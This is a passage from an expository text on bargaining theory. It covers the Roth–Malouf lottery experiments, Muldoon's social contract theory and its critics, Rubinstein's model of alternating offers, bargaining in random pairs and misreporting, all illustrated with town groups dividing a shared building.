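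The experiment treats money as if it were utility. A student might care much more about the first 30 cents than the next 30, which would make the predictions wrong. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1979 experiment that avoids this problem. Pairs of players, who communicated anonymously through computer terminals, divided a set of lottery tickets. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning his own prize, and otherwise won nothing. Each player had only two possible payoffs, so his chance of winning could serve as his utility whatever his attitude to risk.

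In eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes, and in the other eight, each player knew only their own. The table shows player 1's average share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's share | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.91 | −1.32 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 34.60 | −2.50 |
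| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.64 | 2.50 |

Nash's rule predicts equal shares of the tickets, a gap of 0, in every case, and its prediction was good when players knew only their own prize. When they knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, the player with the smaller prize usually got more tickets. On average, they settled between equal chances and equal expected winnings, which would have required a gap of 50 points. When the prizes were equal, the limit on player 2's share made little difference, although the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule predicts a gap of 25 points.

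Scale independence might still have held when players didn't know each other's prizes, so Roth and Malouf ran another experiment in which players divided chips. In some games, player 1 lost two chips for each additional chip player 2 received. Nash's rule predicts 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. When players didn't know what the other's chips were worth, most took 50 each, and their shares differed by an average of 2 to 8 chips, rather than the predicted 37.5. When they knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much, 37 of the 41 efficient agreements fell between an equal division of chips and an equal division of money.

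These results suggest that people look for something both sides can see and count, and tend to divide it equally. In the town, that would probably be floor space. The groups can't easily compare the value of a reading room with that of a hall, but both can count square metres, so they might agree on half the floor each. When both groups get 0 without an agreement, all three rules would instead give the study group more than half. The evidence that the groups would split the floor equally is indirect, though, because the students all wanted money and none of them thought the other player was mistaken about what the chips were for.

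People didn't usually insist on equality when it was wasteful. In one of Roth and Malouf's games, player 1 could have up to 60% of the tickets and player 2 up to 30%, and neither player's share reduced the other's. A strictly egalitarian rule would give them 30% each and leave player 1's other 30% unused. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60% and 30%, and one chose 30% each. This is encouraging for a town that wants to improve a plan for one group without making it worse for another.

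Researchers later ran experiments to find out why knowing the prizes mattered so much. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, review one with prizes of $20 and $5, in which the result depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both amounts. In another, the players learned how many chips were in each other's prizes but not what the chips were worth. They still tended to divide the lottery tickets equally, so this information did not change agreements the way equivalent information about money did.

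Roth and Schoumaker think the answer is what bargainers expect from each other. They imagine someone who has bargained many times against people secretly instructed to let him take 80% of the money. He doesn't know about the instructions, so he expects to do as well against his next opponent, who has heard about his record. If both must write down their demands and will get nothing when the demands are incompatible, she would be taking a risk by asking for more than 20%. Roth and Schoumaker manipulated players' expectations in an experiment and found that different expectations led to different payoffs. A study group that had given way in the town's last few disputes might likewise settle for a small reading room, even if its scores and alternatives were as good as the meeting group's.

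## Trading across issues between people with different perspectives

When two groups divide a single floor, one can gain space only if the other loses it. If they have several things to decide, each can give way on what matters less to it in return for more of what matters most. Groups that disagree about what a task is for can often make such trades, because they care about different features of it.

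### Where the gains come from

Suppose the training group has moved out, and the study and meeting groups still have to settle whether the ground floor should be quiet and who controls the building in the evenings. Each group divides 10 points between these two questions according to how much it wants its way on each.

| | Study group | Meeting group |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the ground floor | 8 | 2 |
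| Points for the evenings | 2 | 8 |
| Score if they split both questions equally | 5 | 5 |
| Score if the study group takes the floor and the meeting group takes the evenings | 8 | 8 |

If the groups split both questions, they might have quiet on alternate days and each control every other evening. Each group would then get 5 of its 10 points, compared with 8 if they trade.

If both groups gave the floor 8 points and the evenings 2, the same trade would leave the study group with 8 and the meeting group with 2. The total would be 10, as it is when they split everything, and neither could gain except at the other's expense. More generally, if the study group gives the floor *a* points and the meeting group gives it *b*, the trade produces a total of

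$$a + (10 - b) = 10 + (a - b)$$

Splitting always produces 10, so the trade adds exactly the difference between the two groups' weights.

Both groups can gain from a trade even if they care most about the same issue. Suppose both care more about the floor, but the study group gives it 8 points and the meeting group 6. A straight swap would leave the meeting group with only 4 points, less than the 5 it would get from splitting both issues evenly. But if the meeting group takes all the evenings and the floor is quiet three-quarters of the time, the study group gets 6 and the meeting group 5.5. The economist David Ricardo similarly argued that two countries can both gain from trade by specialising, even if one of them is better at producing everything.

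These sums assume the two questions are independent. If the desks on a quiet floor leave no room for an evening meeting, control of the evenings is worth less than 8 points.

Disagreement about purpose lets groups gain from trading only if it leads them to weigh features differently. Two groups that cared only about the ground floor, one wanting silence there and the other conversation, would disagree deeply and have nothing to trade. It therefore helps to divide the question of what the building is for into smaller decisions the groups can trade, such as who gets the ground floor, who gets the evenings, how to spend the furniture budget and what to name the building.

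### Muldoon's model

In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, the philosopher Muldoon bases a theory of the social contract on the gains from such trades. John Rawls, in his later work, wanted citizens to argue about the most basic rules by appealing to political values they all share, a practice known as public reason. Muldoon thinks very diverse societies share too few values for this, so he starts from people's differences.

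He describes these as differences of perspective, where a perspective is a way of sorting the world into categories. *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (Frazer 2017), a review with the same title as the book, repeats Muldoon's example of a large grocery store. Vegans look for food without animal products, observant Jews for kosher food and dieters for low-calorie food, and no way of sorting the shelves is objectively best. *Perspectives That Matter* (Fumagalli 2019) adds that a perspective affects what people take an outcome to be, as well as how much they like it. The study group might see a crowded evening in the town's building as a disturbance, while the meeting group might see it as local democracy.

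The first stage of Muldoon's procedure is the "view from everywhere", which he contrasts with the "view from nowhere", the detached standpoint he associates with Rawls and Thomas Nagel. The idea is to collect everyone's beliefs, desires and perspectives, then look for moral claims that many perspectives support independently. The number of perspectives matters, not the number of people. Claims with this support then limit what the parties may bargain about. In the town, the study group might want heating all winter because nobody can write with cold hands, and the meeting group might want it because older residents won't come to a cold hall. The two groups could settle the heating before bargaining.

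Gerald Gaus criticised this stage in a symposium on the book. Scott introduces the symposium in *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*. Gaus argued that a Christian who believes only one path leads to salvation won't be impressed that people can reach a claim by many routes. He also worried that the method favours intellectuals, whose job is to invent new arguments for what they already believe. Muldoon largely accepts the first point, but says the parties can treat the results as stable points of agreement instead of moral truths. He thinks the method is more likely to disadvantage conservatives, who tend to distrust new perspectives, than to favour intellectuals. A small group can mostly avoid both problems by fixing in advance only what every member accepts.

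In the second stage, the parties bargain over benefits and burdens. Muldoon treats a right as a set of permissions and restrictions that apply in certain circumstances. A person who wants a right must offer other people something that makes up for what they would lose, by their own standards, if that person had it. Every party can veto the deal.

Scott illustrates this with Devils Tower in Wyoming, which is sacred to the Lakota and popular with climbers. Someone with traditional Lakota beliefs may care far more about having the site to herself during certain rituals than about being free to preach in public. She would give up some other public good if the climbers stayed away at those times. Scott thinks American law on religious freedom does not allow for such an exchange, because it gives everyone the same rights and tends to protect preaching better than rituals on sacred land.

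The climbers could accept this deal without believing that the rock is sacred. Each party needs only its own reason to endorse the terms, and the parties may even describe the agreement differently.

In the third stage, people live under the terms and return to the first stage with what they have learned. Muldoon takes this idea from John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living", and describes the resulting justice as a trajectory rather than an end state. In Scott's sketch of how institutions might support this, a group would say what it wants to try and what it would pay, receive a little public money if enough others backed the idea, and win wider support if the trial went well. The town could try silent mornings this way for three months.

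But Gaus asked how people who score results differently could learn from the same trial. If Alf gives a result 100 and Betty gives it 0, her report is useless to him. Hong and Page avoid this by giving all their problem solvers one scoring function. Muldoon replies that the report needn't be a single score. After the trial of silent mornings, the town could publish the noise level, the number of visitors and the hours of use, and each group could weigh these figures for itself. The groups would probably still disagree about whether the trial had succeeded, but each would know better what to ask for next.

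### Why Muldoon prefers bargaining to public reason

Muldoon prefers bargaining to deliberation within a common political framework, partly because such a framework puts minorities at a double disadvantage. Few other people share their goals, and the reasons they would naturally give don't count as public reasons. He also objects that public reason typically requires people to agree on why they are adopting a rule as well as on the rule itself, which he considers far too much to expect.

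He also doubts that argument changes many minds. Americans became more accepting of gay people, he says, mainly because they discovered that they knew some, and video evidence did more than new arguments to change attitudes to police violence. These examples are plausible, but the Deliberative Polls suggest that he underrates discussion, since the winning option changed on most issues after a weekend of discussion. Bargainers need to talk in any case, because the study group can't offer the evenings to the meeting group until it learns how much the meeting group wants them.

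Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own abilities, social position or values, so that they could not favour themselves. Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014), in *Disagreement behind the veil of ignorance*, argue that the veil removes disagreement due to self-interest but leaves deeper moral disagreement in place. People who sincerely want the best institutions for everyone can still disagree about how to measure "best". Some might look at the resources people have, and others at what people are able to do with them. They might also disagree about how much weight to give future generations.

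This fits the town well. Even if the residents did not know which rooms they would use, their views of what the building is for might not change.

For disagreements behind the veil, however, Muldoon and colleagues recommend models of consensus. The best known is the Lehrer–Wagner model, in which people average their opinions using weights based on respect, much as Sahrani's simulated voters did. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, conclude that such models have trouble with disputes about unknown facts but are quite promising for disputes that aren't factual.

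Consensus of this kind would remove the gains from trade. If the study and meeting groups respected each other equally and averaged their points, both would give 5 to the floor and 5 to the evenings. The trade would then be worth 5 points to each group, the same as splitting everything evenly. The groups would have to choose between agreeing on their priorities and trading to get more of what each already wanted.

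### Fair procedures with uneven results

In *Explorando tradeoffs na acomodação da diversidade moral* (2021), the Portuguese translation of a 2017 paper, Muldoon studies how differences between people affect even a simple procedure for sharing a cake. One person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. The cutter doesn't know which piece she will get, so she cuts it in half.

Now suppose they are sharing an avocado, a banana, a carrot and a date. The cutter likes the avocado and the banana best, so she pairs the avocado with the date and the banana with the carrot, and would be happy with either pair. But the other person loves bananas and is allergic to dates, so he clearly prefers the banana and the carrot. If he had divided the food, the pairs would have been different. Muldoon argues that the procedure is still fair. He compares it to what Rawls called pure procedural justice, as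 in a coin toss, where there is no independent standard for the right result.

The town's two questions show how large the difference can be. Suppose the study group divides and knows nothing about the meeting group's priorities. To be safe, it needs two packages that it scores at 5 each, one with a quiet floor for five-eighths of the time and one with the floor for the remaining time plus all the evenings. The meeting group takes the second package, which it scores at 8.75, and the study group gets 5. If the meeting group divides and the study group chooses, the scores are reversed. Neither group can safely offer the straight swap that would give each of them 8, because the other group might take the part the divider wanted.

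The study group would have the advantage instead if it knew the meeting group's points. It could offer a package with slightly more than five-eighths of the evenings. The meeting group would choose this package, leaving the study group with the whole floor and the rest of the evenings, worth almost 8.75 points. A group therefore has some reason to hide its priorities, although both groups need to reveal them to find the best trade.

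Muldoon then adds peanuts to the basket, which could contaminate the other food for someone with an allergy. The peanuts stand for behaviour that some people see as harmful even when they take no part in it. People with different perspectives see different harms. For example, French officials objected to swimwear that covered Muslim women's bodies, and some feminists argue that pornography harms all women, including those who never appear in it or watch it.

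A society could let people veto whatever they see as harmful. This sounds like the traditional liberal principle that the state should restrict people only to prevent harm to others, but in a very diverse society it could rule out a great deal. Alternatively, a society could ban only what nearly everyone sees as harmful and balance the remaining burdens, so that everyone puts up with some of them in return for more freedom. Muldoon would probably choose to balance burdens, but he thinks either approach can be justified, depending on the people involved. Someone with a mild peanut allergy might accept peanuts in exchange for something else, whereas someone with a deadly one would insist on removing them.

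In the town, the study group may see talking as harmful, while the meeting group may see a rule of silence as harmful. If each group could veto whatever it saw as harmful, they could not open the ground floor at all. Trading the floor for the evenings balances the burdens between them. Some commitments may not be tradable at all, and a group that has them is more like the person with the dangerous allergy.

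### Objections that apply to a small group

Muldoon gives every party an equal veto, but this doesn't give them equal power. In Scott's symposium, Cynthia Stark discusses Richard Braithwaite's example of two musicians who live close together. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Luke has more to fear if they fail to agree, so Braithwaite's solution gives Matthew 26 evenings of playing to Luke's 17. Rawls thought something had clearly gone wrong. Stark concludes that people's preferences alone can give them an advantage, even if nobody is richer or better connected.

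Muldoon replies that real bargains involve many people and many issues. A drummer who ignored his neighbours would soon need something from them, and they could leave him out of their other arrangements. This answer is reasonable for a whole society but weaker for a group whose members share only one task, because they have fewer chances to penalize an inconsiderate member. The study group is in Luke's position, since readers suffer from talk more than talkers suffer from reading. If the building were open to everyone without any rules, the meeting group could carry on talking. The locked door protects the study group, because neither group can use the building until both agree.

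Southwood objects that Muldoon shows the benefits of diversity mainly through economic examples. Southwood might buy good cheese from a supporter of the French far-right politician Marine Le Pen, or sell his house to a creationist. But he wouldn't bargain with the Le Pen supporter about immigration policy or with the creationist about what schools should teach, and he doesn't see what he would gain. The trade between the floor and the evenings shows that gains needn't be economic. Still, his objection would apply if the groups were writing a single curriculum, where one side might regard any concession as teaching something false.

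Ill will can also prevent a trade. Fred D'Agostino argues in the symposium that what counts as a gain depends on a person's perspective, and that some people would rather lose something than see their opponents benefit. To estimate how strong this feeling must be to prevent a trade, suppose each group subtracts *k* points for every point the other gets. Trading is then worth 8 − 8*k* to each group, and splitting is worth 5 − 5*k*. Trading remains better as long as *k* is less than 1, which means until the groups mind each other's gains as much as they value their own. But in a lopsided deal where one group gets 5 and the other gets 8.75, the group with 5 would prefer to split everything if it felt any ill will at all.

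Muldoon agrees with much of this and says that no single argument will win everyone over. He hopes that people who don't care about greater wealth may value more interesting food, more varied music or the chance to convert their neighbours. Frazer points out that some people value homogeneity for its own sake, and that it isn't irrational for them to give up other benefits to keep it. A small group can include such people too. A member of the study group who thinks that a building should have one purpose, and that sharing spoils it, won't see any number of quiet mornings as enough compensation for the meetings.

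Southwood also worries about constant renegotiation, because people need to know that an agreement will last before they can plan around it. Suppose the town's study group pays for soundproofing because it expects to keep the ground floor. A year later, the meeting group could ask to renegotiate, knowing that the study group can't take the soundproofing elsewhere. Muldoon values revision because it lets people correct their mistakes, and the town could get much of this benefit by revising only what is easy to change. It could review the evening timetable every year but guarantee the quiet floor for ten years.

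Stark also objects that agreeing to an arrangement doesn't make it a good one. If she agrees to bring someone a stolen bicycle every week, she may have a reason to keep her word, but the arrangement is no better for it. She accepts that Muldoon's parties would probably reject oppressive rules, because everyone in a contract for a whole society is supposed to have a veto, including the people who would suffer under those rules. Her objection may be more serious for small groups, whose agreements can affect people outside them. In the town, the study and meeting groups might agree to keep teenagers out of the building without giving them a say.

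Muldoon replies to Stark that the more moral content a theorist builds into a contract, the fewer people will feel bound by it. He thinks parties to a fair bargain have both moral and selfish reasons to honour it. But this doesn't help people who took no part in the bargain, so a small group should ask who else its decision affects.

### Objections about whole societies

Some of the criticism depends on the size of Muldoon's project. Muldoon wants an actual agreement, but Southwood can't see how everyone in a country could make one about its basic institutions, and suspects that Muldoon is describing a hypothetical agreement. This objection doesn't apply to two groups in a town, who can meet and sign an agreement.

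Basic rights are also a larger issue for a country than for the town. Frazer objects that Muldoon's model opens everything to bargaining, including individual rights. Mill wanted people to take risks with their own lives, but a political experiment can harm people who never agreed to it, and if it fails, the correction may come too late for them. Muldoon's general position is that any moral agreement a society already has will limit its bargains, and that a theorist can't assume agreement where there is none. Frazer's objection therefore still applies to a society with little agreement about rights. The town's residents are safer because they keep their legal rights whatever they decide about the evenings.

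Frazer also says the model leaves out power, since some people may prefer force to bargaining. He thinks that to rule this out, Muldoon would need a shared commitment not to impose terms on others, which might look a lot like the Rawlsian reasonableness Muldoon rejects. In the town, neither group can seize the building because the council owns it. Other kinds of power matter at any scale. Fumagalli mentions patience, reputation and the ability to make proposals, and notes that vulnerable people may find it hard to leave an agreement or even to gain recognition as negotiators. When Arnold Farr raised a similar concern, Muldoon replied that equal vetoes push the parties towards a fairer deal and that loud or charismatic people distort deliberation too. But a veto is worth more to a party with a good alternative, such as the meeting group's church hall.

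Southwood argues that Muldoon concedes too much to existing injustice. Some earlier contract theorists used a "Lockean proviso" to stop people from using what they had acquired unjustly to gain an advantage in the bargain. Muldoon's model has no such rule, and it also takes people's prejudices as given. Southwood expects those who get a bad deal because of past wrongs to break the agreement whenever they can get away with it.

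Farr makes a related point about the United States, where domination helped to create some of the groups that would now have to bargain. He thinks their claims to redress differ from ordinary interests. Muldoon answers that his model gives existing institutions no special protection, since everything is open to negotiation unless a broad range of perspectives supports it. He promises that everyone will gain in absolute terms, but not that everyone will keep their relative position, because keeping those positions fixed would preserve unjust hierarchies. He admits he has no good answer to how a society should treat people who feel the loss of their relative position when others have a fair claim to compensation for past harm.

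Southwood's own proposal is to ask what fully rational people would agree on for people as they actually are. He adapts an example of a squash player who is such a bad loser that he would punch his opponent if he went to shake hands. A better version of the player would shake hands, but would advise the real one to stay away. Similarly, ideal negotiators could take prejudice into account when choosing rules without being prejudiced themselves. This would keep bad attitudes from shaping the terms directly. But someone would still have to work out what the ideal negotiators would agree on, and the study and meeting groups might well disagree about that.

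Boettcher (2019), in *Diversity, toleration and recent social contract theory*, questions Muldoon's claim that bargaining explains stability and the acceptance of diversity better than the traditional ideal of toleration does. Muldoon wants to distribute the gains from cooperation in proportion to what each party contributes. Boettcher expects many people to reject this principle because it is too vague or could lead to great inequality. Such inequality might arise in a country where some people can contribute very little to production. In the two-issue example, the extra 6 points exist only if both groups agree, so their contributions are equal and each gets 3.

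Boettcher adds that Muldoon tends to reduce the benefits of cooperation to gains from trade, and that we need the standards of public reason, which Muldoon seems to abandon, to tell better forms of toleration from worse ones. A country needs such standards because its citizens must live with many practices that bring them no obvious benefit. The meeting group has an easier task because it only has to put up with a quiet ground floor, and it can see every evening what it received in return.

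## Offers, random pairs, lotteries and turns

A bargaining solution identifies an agreement, but the groups still need a way to reach one. They could take turns making offers, let random pairs of residents negotiate, toss a coin, or each use the whole building in turn.

### Taking turns to make offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a simple kind of haggling. One party proposes a way to divide something, and the other either accepts or refuses and makes the next offer. This could go on forever, but both sides lose something when agreement is delayed.

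Suppose the study and meeting groups have to divide a furniture budget between desks and stacking chairs, and they can make one offer a month. Each group has a discount factor, δ, that measures its patience. A group with a δ of 0.9 would be equally happy with 90% of the budget now or all of it next month.

Let *x* be the share that the study group gets when it makes the offer, and *y* the share that the meeting group gets when it makes the offer. If the meeting group refuses, it can expect *y* a month later, which is worth δ₂*y* today. The study group has to offer that much and has no reason to offer more:

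$$1 - x = \delta_2 y$$

By the same reasoning, the meeting group offers the study group 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Combining the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

$$x = \frac{1 - \delta_2}{1 - \delta_1 \delta_2}$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, the study group gets 0.526 of the budget by making the first offer. If the meeting group's factor is 0.8 instead, the study group gets 0.714. It would still get 0.643 if the meeting group made the first offer, so patience matters more here than going first.

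Even if the meeting group announced that it would never take less than 70%, it would do better to accept 65% now. If it expected to get 70% next month, that would be worth only 63% today at a discount factor of 0.9. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, proves that only one division is left once the parties ignore threats that nobody would want to carry out.

The groups could divide the floor in the same way. As before, a reading share of *x* is worth *x* to the study group and 1 − *x*² to the meeting group. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the study group would propose 0.607 of the floor for reading, and the meeting group would propose 0.547. At 0.99, the offers are 0.580 and 0.574. As the groups lose less from delay, both offers approach 0.577, the Nash solution. The two offers always have the same Nash product, so they lie on either side of the division that maximises it, and they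 meet there as the gap between them shrinks. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that the offers converge whether the parties are impatient or fear that a refusal might end the talks.

If one group is less patient, the offers approach the weighted version of the Nash solution instead. For example, if delay erodes the meeting group's score twice as fast, the study group's gain gets twice the weight. Impatience is one source of unequal bargaining power.

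*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reviews what happens when the assumptions change. Suppose each month of talks costs the study group 1% of the furniture budget and the meeting group 2%, whatever split they agree on. The study group then gets the whole budget if it makes the first offer and 99% if it doesn't. Real groups seem unlikely to let such a small difference in costs determine the outcome.

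The prediction can also fail when the parties can't divide things finely. If two equally patient players can split a dollar only into whole cents and their discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. The same would be true of ten equal rooms and a discount factor above 0.9, because it would always be worth waiting a month to gain one more room.

A third party causes a similar problem. In an example by Avner Shaked, three players take turns proposing how to divide a cake. If their discount factor is at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium, because the players can punish a proposer who asks for more than expected. Someone refuses the offer, and everyone then expects that person to get the whole cake, which makes refusing worth the delay. The town's three original groups could therefore settle on almost anything, depending on what they expect of one another.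 Ray shows that the answer is definite if the players ignore everything that happened before the current offer. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the first to refuse proposes next, the first proposer gets 0.357 of the cake and the others get 0.321 each.

Laboratory results have not matched the theory closely. According to *Discounting in finite time bargaining experiments*, earlier studies of this kind of bargaining found that discount factors and the number of rounds made no difference. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the results when players had unequal discount factors, and that allowing for a tendency to refuse unfair offers helped explain the data. So a patient study group that demanded 0.714 of the budget might be refused.

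### Bargaining in random pairs

In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) propose a procedure for groups too large to bargain all together. They imagine a university that wants to spend millions of dollars on its campus. A ballot might offer a new gym, library or student centre. People who negotiated could come up with something that wasn't on the ballot, such as new gym equipment, better dining halls and some money for scholarships.

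The procedure starts from one member's favourite option. Two random members then bargain, knowing that this option will stand if they can't agree. Whatever they settle on becomes the fallback for the next random pair. After a fixed number of rounds, the group adopts the latest outcome.

Suppose the town's residents are deciding how many of ten bays on the ground floor to use for meetings, and each resident dislikes an outcome in proportion to its distance from her favourite number. One member of a pair wants 2 bays and the other wants 8. If the fallback is 10, they settle on 8, which is two bays closer to each of their favourites. The product of their gains (the Nash product) is then 2 × 2 = 4, whereas settling on 7 would give 3 × 1 = 3. If the fallback is 5, any change would be worse for one of them, so they stay at 5. In both cases, the result is the median of the two favourites and the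 fallback.

Fain and colleagues judge an outcome by its social cost, which is the total distance between the outcome and everyone's favourite. They call the ratio of this cost to the lowest possible cost the "distortion". Their main guarantee covers options that form a median graph. This is a network in which, for any three points, exactly one point lies on shortest routes between all three pairs. Lines, grids and trees are examples. After *t* rounds, the expected distortion is at most

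$$1.208 + \frac{6}{2^t}$$

After nine rounds, the expected cost is within 22% of the lowest possible, whatever the group's size. The town would need to sample at most 20 residents at random.

The proof treats a plan as a list of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose one of them is whether to keep the ground floor quiet, and only the study group, a third of the residents, wants this. Two random residents both want quiet with probability 1/9 and both oppose it with probability 4/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the previous answer stands. After many rounds, the probability that the floor is quiet is

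$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 4/9} = \frac{1}{5}$$

On average, 40% of residents then get the answer they didn't want. The best answer would disappoint 33%, so the distortion is 1.2. The worst case, just under 1.208, occurs when the minority is about 29% of the group.

Simpler methods have worse guarantees. Fain and colleagues show that the distortion can be as high as 2 if a method can only choose someone's favourite, and at least 1.316 if it can also choose the result of a single round of bargaining. So both the compromises and the repeated rounds help. Having everyone bargain at once would not help, because somebody would usually object to any change from the fallback.

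#### Whether the groups share one map

The guarantee assumes that everyone shares the same map of the options and judges each one by its distance from their favourite. Suppose the town's map had the divided building in the centre and the three single-use plans at equal distances around it. After many rounds, the procedure would choose the divided building 40% of the time and each single-use plan 20%. Even then, it would miss the best plan, the divided building, more often than not, because two members of the same group sometimes bargain together and choose their own favourite.

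Neither this map nor any other that puts each group at its favourite plan can fit the groups' actual scores, because that would require three conditions that can't all hold. To fit the study group's scores, the hall must be closer to the reading room than the workshop is. To fit the meeting group's scores, the workshop must be closer to the hall than the reading room is. To fit the training group's scores, the reading room must be closer to the workshop than the hall is.

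If the residents bargained over the four plans using these scores, they would never reach the divided building. Suppose the fallback is the workshop and the pair comes from the study and meeting groups. The hall would raise their scores by 3 and 6, a Nash product of 18, while the divided building would raise them by 5 and 2, a product of 10, so they choose the hall. The other mixed pairs also choose a single-use plan, unless the fallback is already one partner's favourite, in which case she refuses to move. The town would go from one single-use plan to another until the rounds ran out.

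Groups with different ideas of what a task is for may also disagree about what the options are. For example, two floor plans with the same noise level may look identical to the study group but completely different to the training group.

If the members share a map but it isn't a median graph, Fain and colleagues can guarantee only a distortion of at most 3. In the worst case, each pair has a private deal that suits the two of them slightly better than a compromise that would suit everyone. For example, a librarian and a debater might agree on a room only they would use, and every other pair might make a similar deal.

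#### Later results

The 1.208 guarantee depends on the map, and it also assumes that every pair reaches the Nash solution. In *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining*, Dharan, Guru and Sun (2023) note that people in behavioural studies don't always bargain this way. They simulate what happens when pairs depart from the Nash solution, for example because one person has more bargaining power.

Other researchers have looked for guarantees that hold on any map. Without discussion, no voting rule based only on rankings, with no element of chance, can guarantee a distortion below 3. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) models small random groups that discuss two options at a time and choose the one with the smaller total distance from their members. The option that wins the most contests becomes the whole group's choice. This guarantees a distortion of at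 most 2.78 with groups of three and 4.41 with pairs. *Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2025) improves the guarantee for pairs by matching people who disagree about the two options. Its method guarantees a distortion of at most 3 in general and 2 when there are only two options.

These figures are higher than 1.208 partly because they cover every possible map, so they don't show that the newer procedures are worse. In the newer models, people can also stand anywhere on the map instead of at their favourite option, so majority cycles like the town's can occur. But everyone must still rank the same set of options, and the people in each discussion have to compare how strongly they feel. A study group member and a trainee who disagree about what the building is for may have no common unit for that comparison.

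### Lotteries and turns

The study and meeting groups could also toss a coin and give the whole floor to the winner. The table compares this with dividing the floor.

| Arrangement | Study group | Meeting group |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for the whole floor | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Nash division | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| Mixed building that works badly | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both groups do worse with the coin toss than with the Nash division, because the meeting group hardly minds giving up the first part of the floor, but an all-or-nothing lottery cannot divide the floor.

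But if conversations carried through the walls of a mixed building and each group scored it at only 0.3, both would prefer the coin toss. More generally, some lottery is better for both groups whenever their scores for the mixed building add up to less than 1. For example, if the study group scored it at 0.6 and the meeting group at 0.3, a lottery with a 65% chance of an all-reading building would give them 0.65 and 0.35 on average.

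A larger group could pick a member at random and adopt her favourite option, a method called random dictatorship. Nobody can gain by lying about her favourite, because her answer matters only if she is picked. In the town's original case, this lottery would give each group an average score of 5, compared with 6 for the divided building.

Random dictatorship also gives unusual views more influence than bargaining in random pairs does. If 1% of members want one of two options and everyone else wants the other, random dictatorship chooses the unpopular one 1% of the time. With random pairs, this happens only about once in 10,000 in the long run, because two people who share the rare view have to meet. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, 2018) proposes a method in which one random member chooses between the favourites of two others. This limits the risk of a very bad result, but it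 can't produce a compromise that is nobody's favourite, such as the divided building.

Taking turns avoids the risk that one group loses the building for good. If the groups had the whole building in alternate years, each would use it half the time. The group that went first would have a small advantage, because it would get its years sooner. If both groups value each year at 0.9 times the year before, the first group gets 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.526, of the total value, the same share as the first proposer gets of the furniture budget. The groups could toss a coin for the first turn, or make the turns shorter, though each changeover takes time and money.

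Turns also depend on each group's willingness to leave when its year is over. Suppose the council would lock the building permanently if a group refused to go. The group would gain one extra year, worth 1 point, but lose every second year after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later years are worth

$$\frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9^2} = 4.7$$

The group would therefore do better to leave. It would be tempted to stay only if its discount factor were below 0.618. Without a penalty like the locked door, the group in possession would have little reason to give up the building.

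Turns suit some purposes better than others. Residents can read by day and meet in the evening if somebody moves the chairs, but they can't move a workshop's heavy machines out every second year.

### False reports

Bargaining rules can reward a group for lying about its fallback. The meeting group's fallback, the church hall, is worth 0.4 to it, and Nash's rule then gives the reading room 0.447 of the floor. If the meeting group claims that the hall is worth 0.6, the rule maximises *x*(0.4 − *x*²), where *x* is the reading room's share, and that share falls to 0.365. The meeting group's true score rises from 0.8 to 0.867.

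The lie becomes dangerous if the study group lies too. Suppose it claims that a locked building is worth 0.65 to it because it has somewhere else to read. No division of the floor would then seem acceptable to both groups, and they might leave the building locked even though many divisions would make both better off.

The value of a false claim also depends on the kind of fallback. Binmore and colleagues distinguish between the outcome if something outside the parties' control ends the talks and an alternative that a party can leave for at any time. If the council might end the talks at any moment, forcing the meeting group to use the church hall, the hall belongs in Nash's formula. But if the talks can continue for as long as the groups want and the meeting group can leave at any time, the hall affects the agreement only if it is better than what the group would get by staying.

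Without the hall, the meeting group would score 0.667, so a hall worth 0.4 would make no difference, and neither would a false claim that it was worth 0.6. A claim of 0.75 would matter if the study group believed it, because the study group would have to give up half the floor to keep the meeting group from leaving. The study group could also refuse, and the meeting group would then have to choose between backing down and moving to a hall worth only 0.4.

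This result doesn't hold in every kind of negotiation. Shaked found that if a party can walk out right after the other side refuses its offer, there are several equilibria, and in some of them the other side believes the threat to leave. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached very different conclusions about outside alternatives in a somewhat different model. Still, if a town puts the groups' reported fallbacks into a formula, the groups have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The town could ask for evidence, such as a rent quote from the church, but the quote wouldn't show how well the hall serves the meeting group's purpose.

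Groups can also lie about their patience. When the study group makes the first offer, the less patient meeting group gets 0.286 of the furniture budget. It would get 0.474 if it convinced the study group that its discount factor was 0.9 instead of 0.8.

Bargaining in random pairs offers better protection against misreporting, at least on a median graph. Fain and colleagues prove that no member can gain there by misreporting her favourite option if everyone else reports honestly. In the pair that wanted 2 and 8 bays, with a fallback of 5, the member who wanted 2 would still get 5 if she claimed to want none. But the proof doesn't cover the town's actual scores. When the fallback is the workshop, a study group member who bargains with someone from the meeting group ends up with the hall, which she scores at 4. If she pretended to like the hall no better than the workshop, the pair would choose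 the divided building, which she scores at 6 and which beats every other plan in a majority vote.

### Compromise or persuasion

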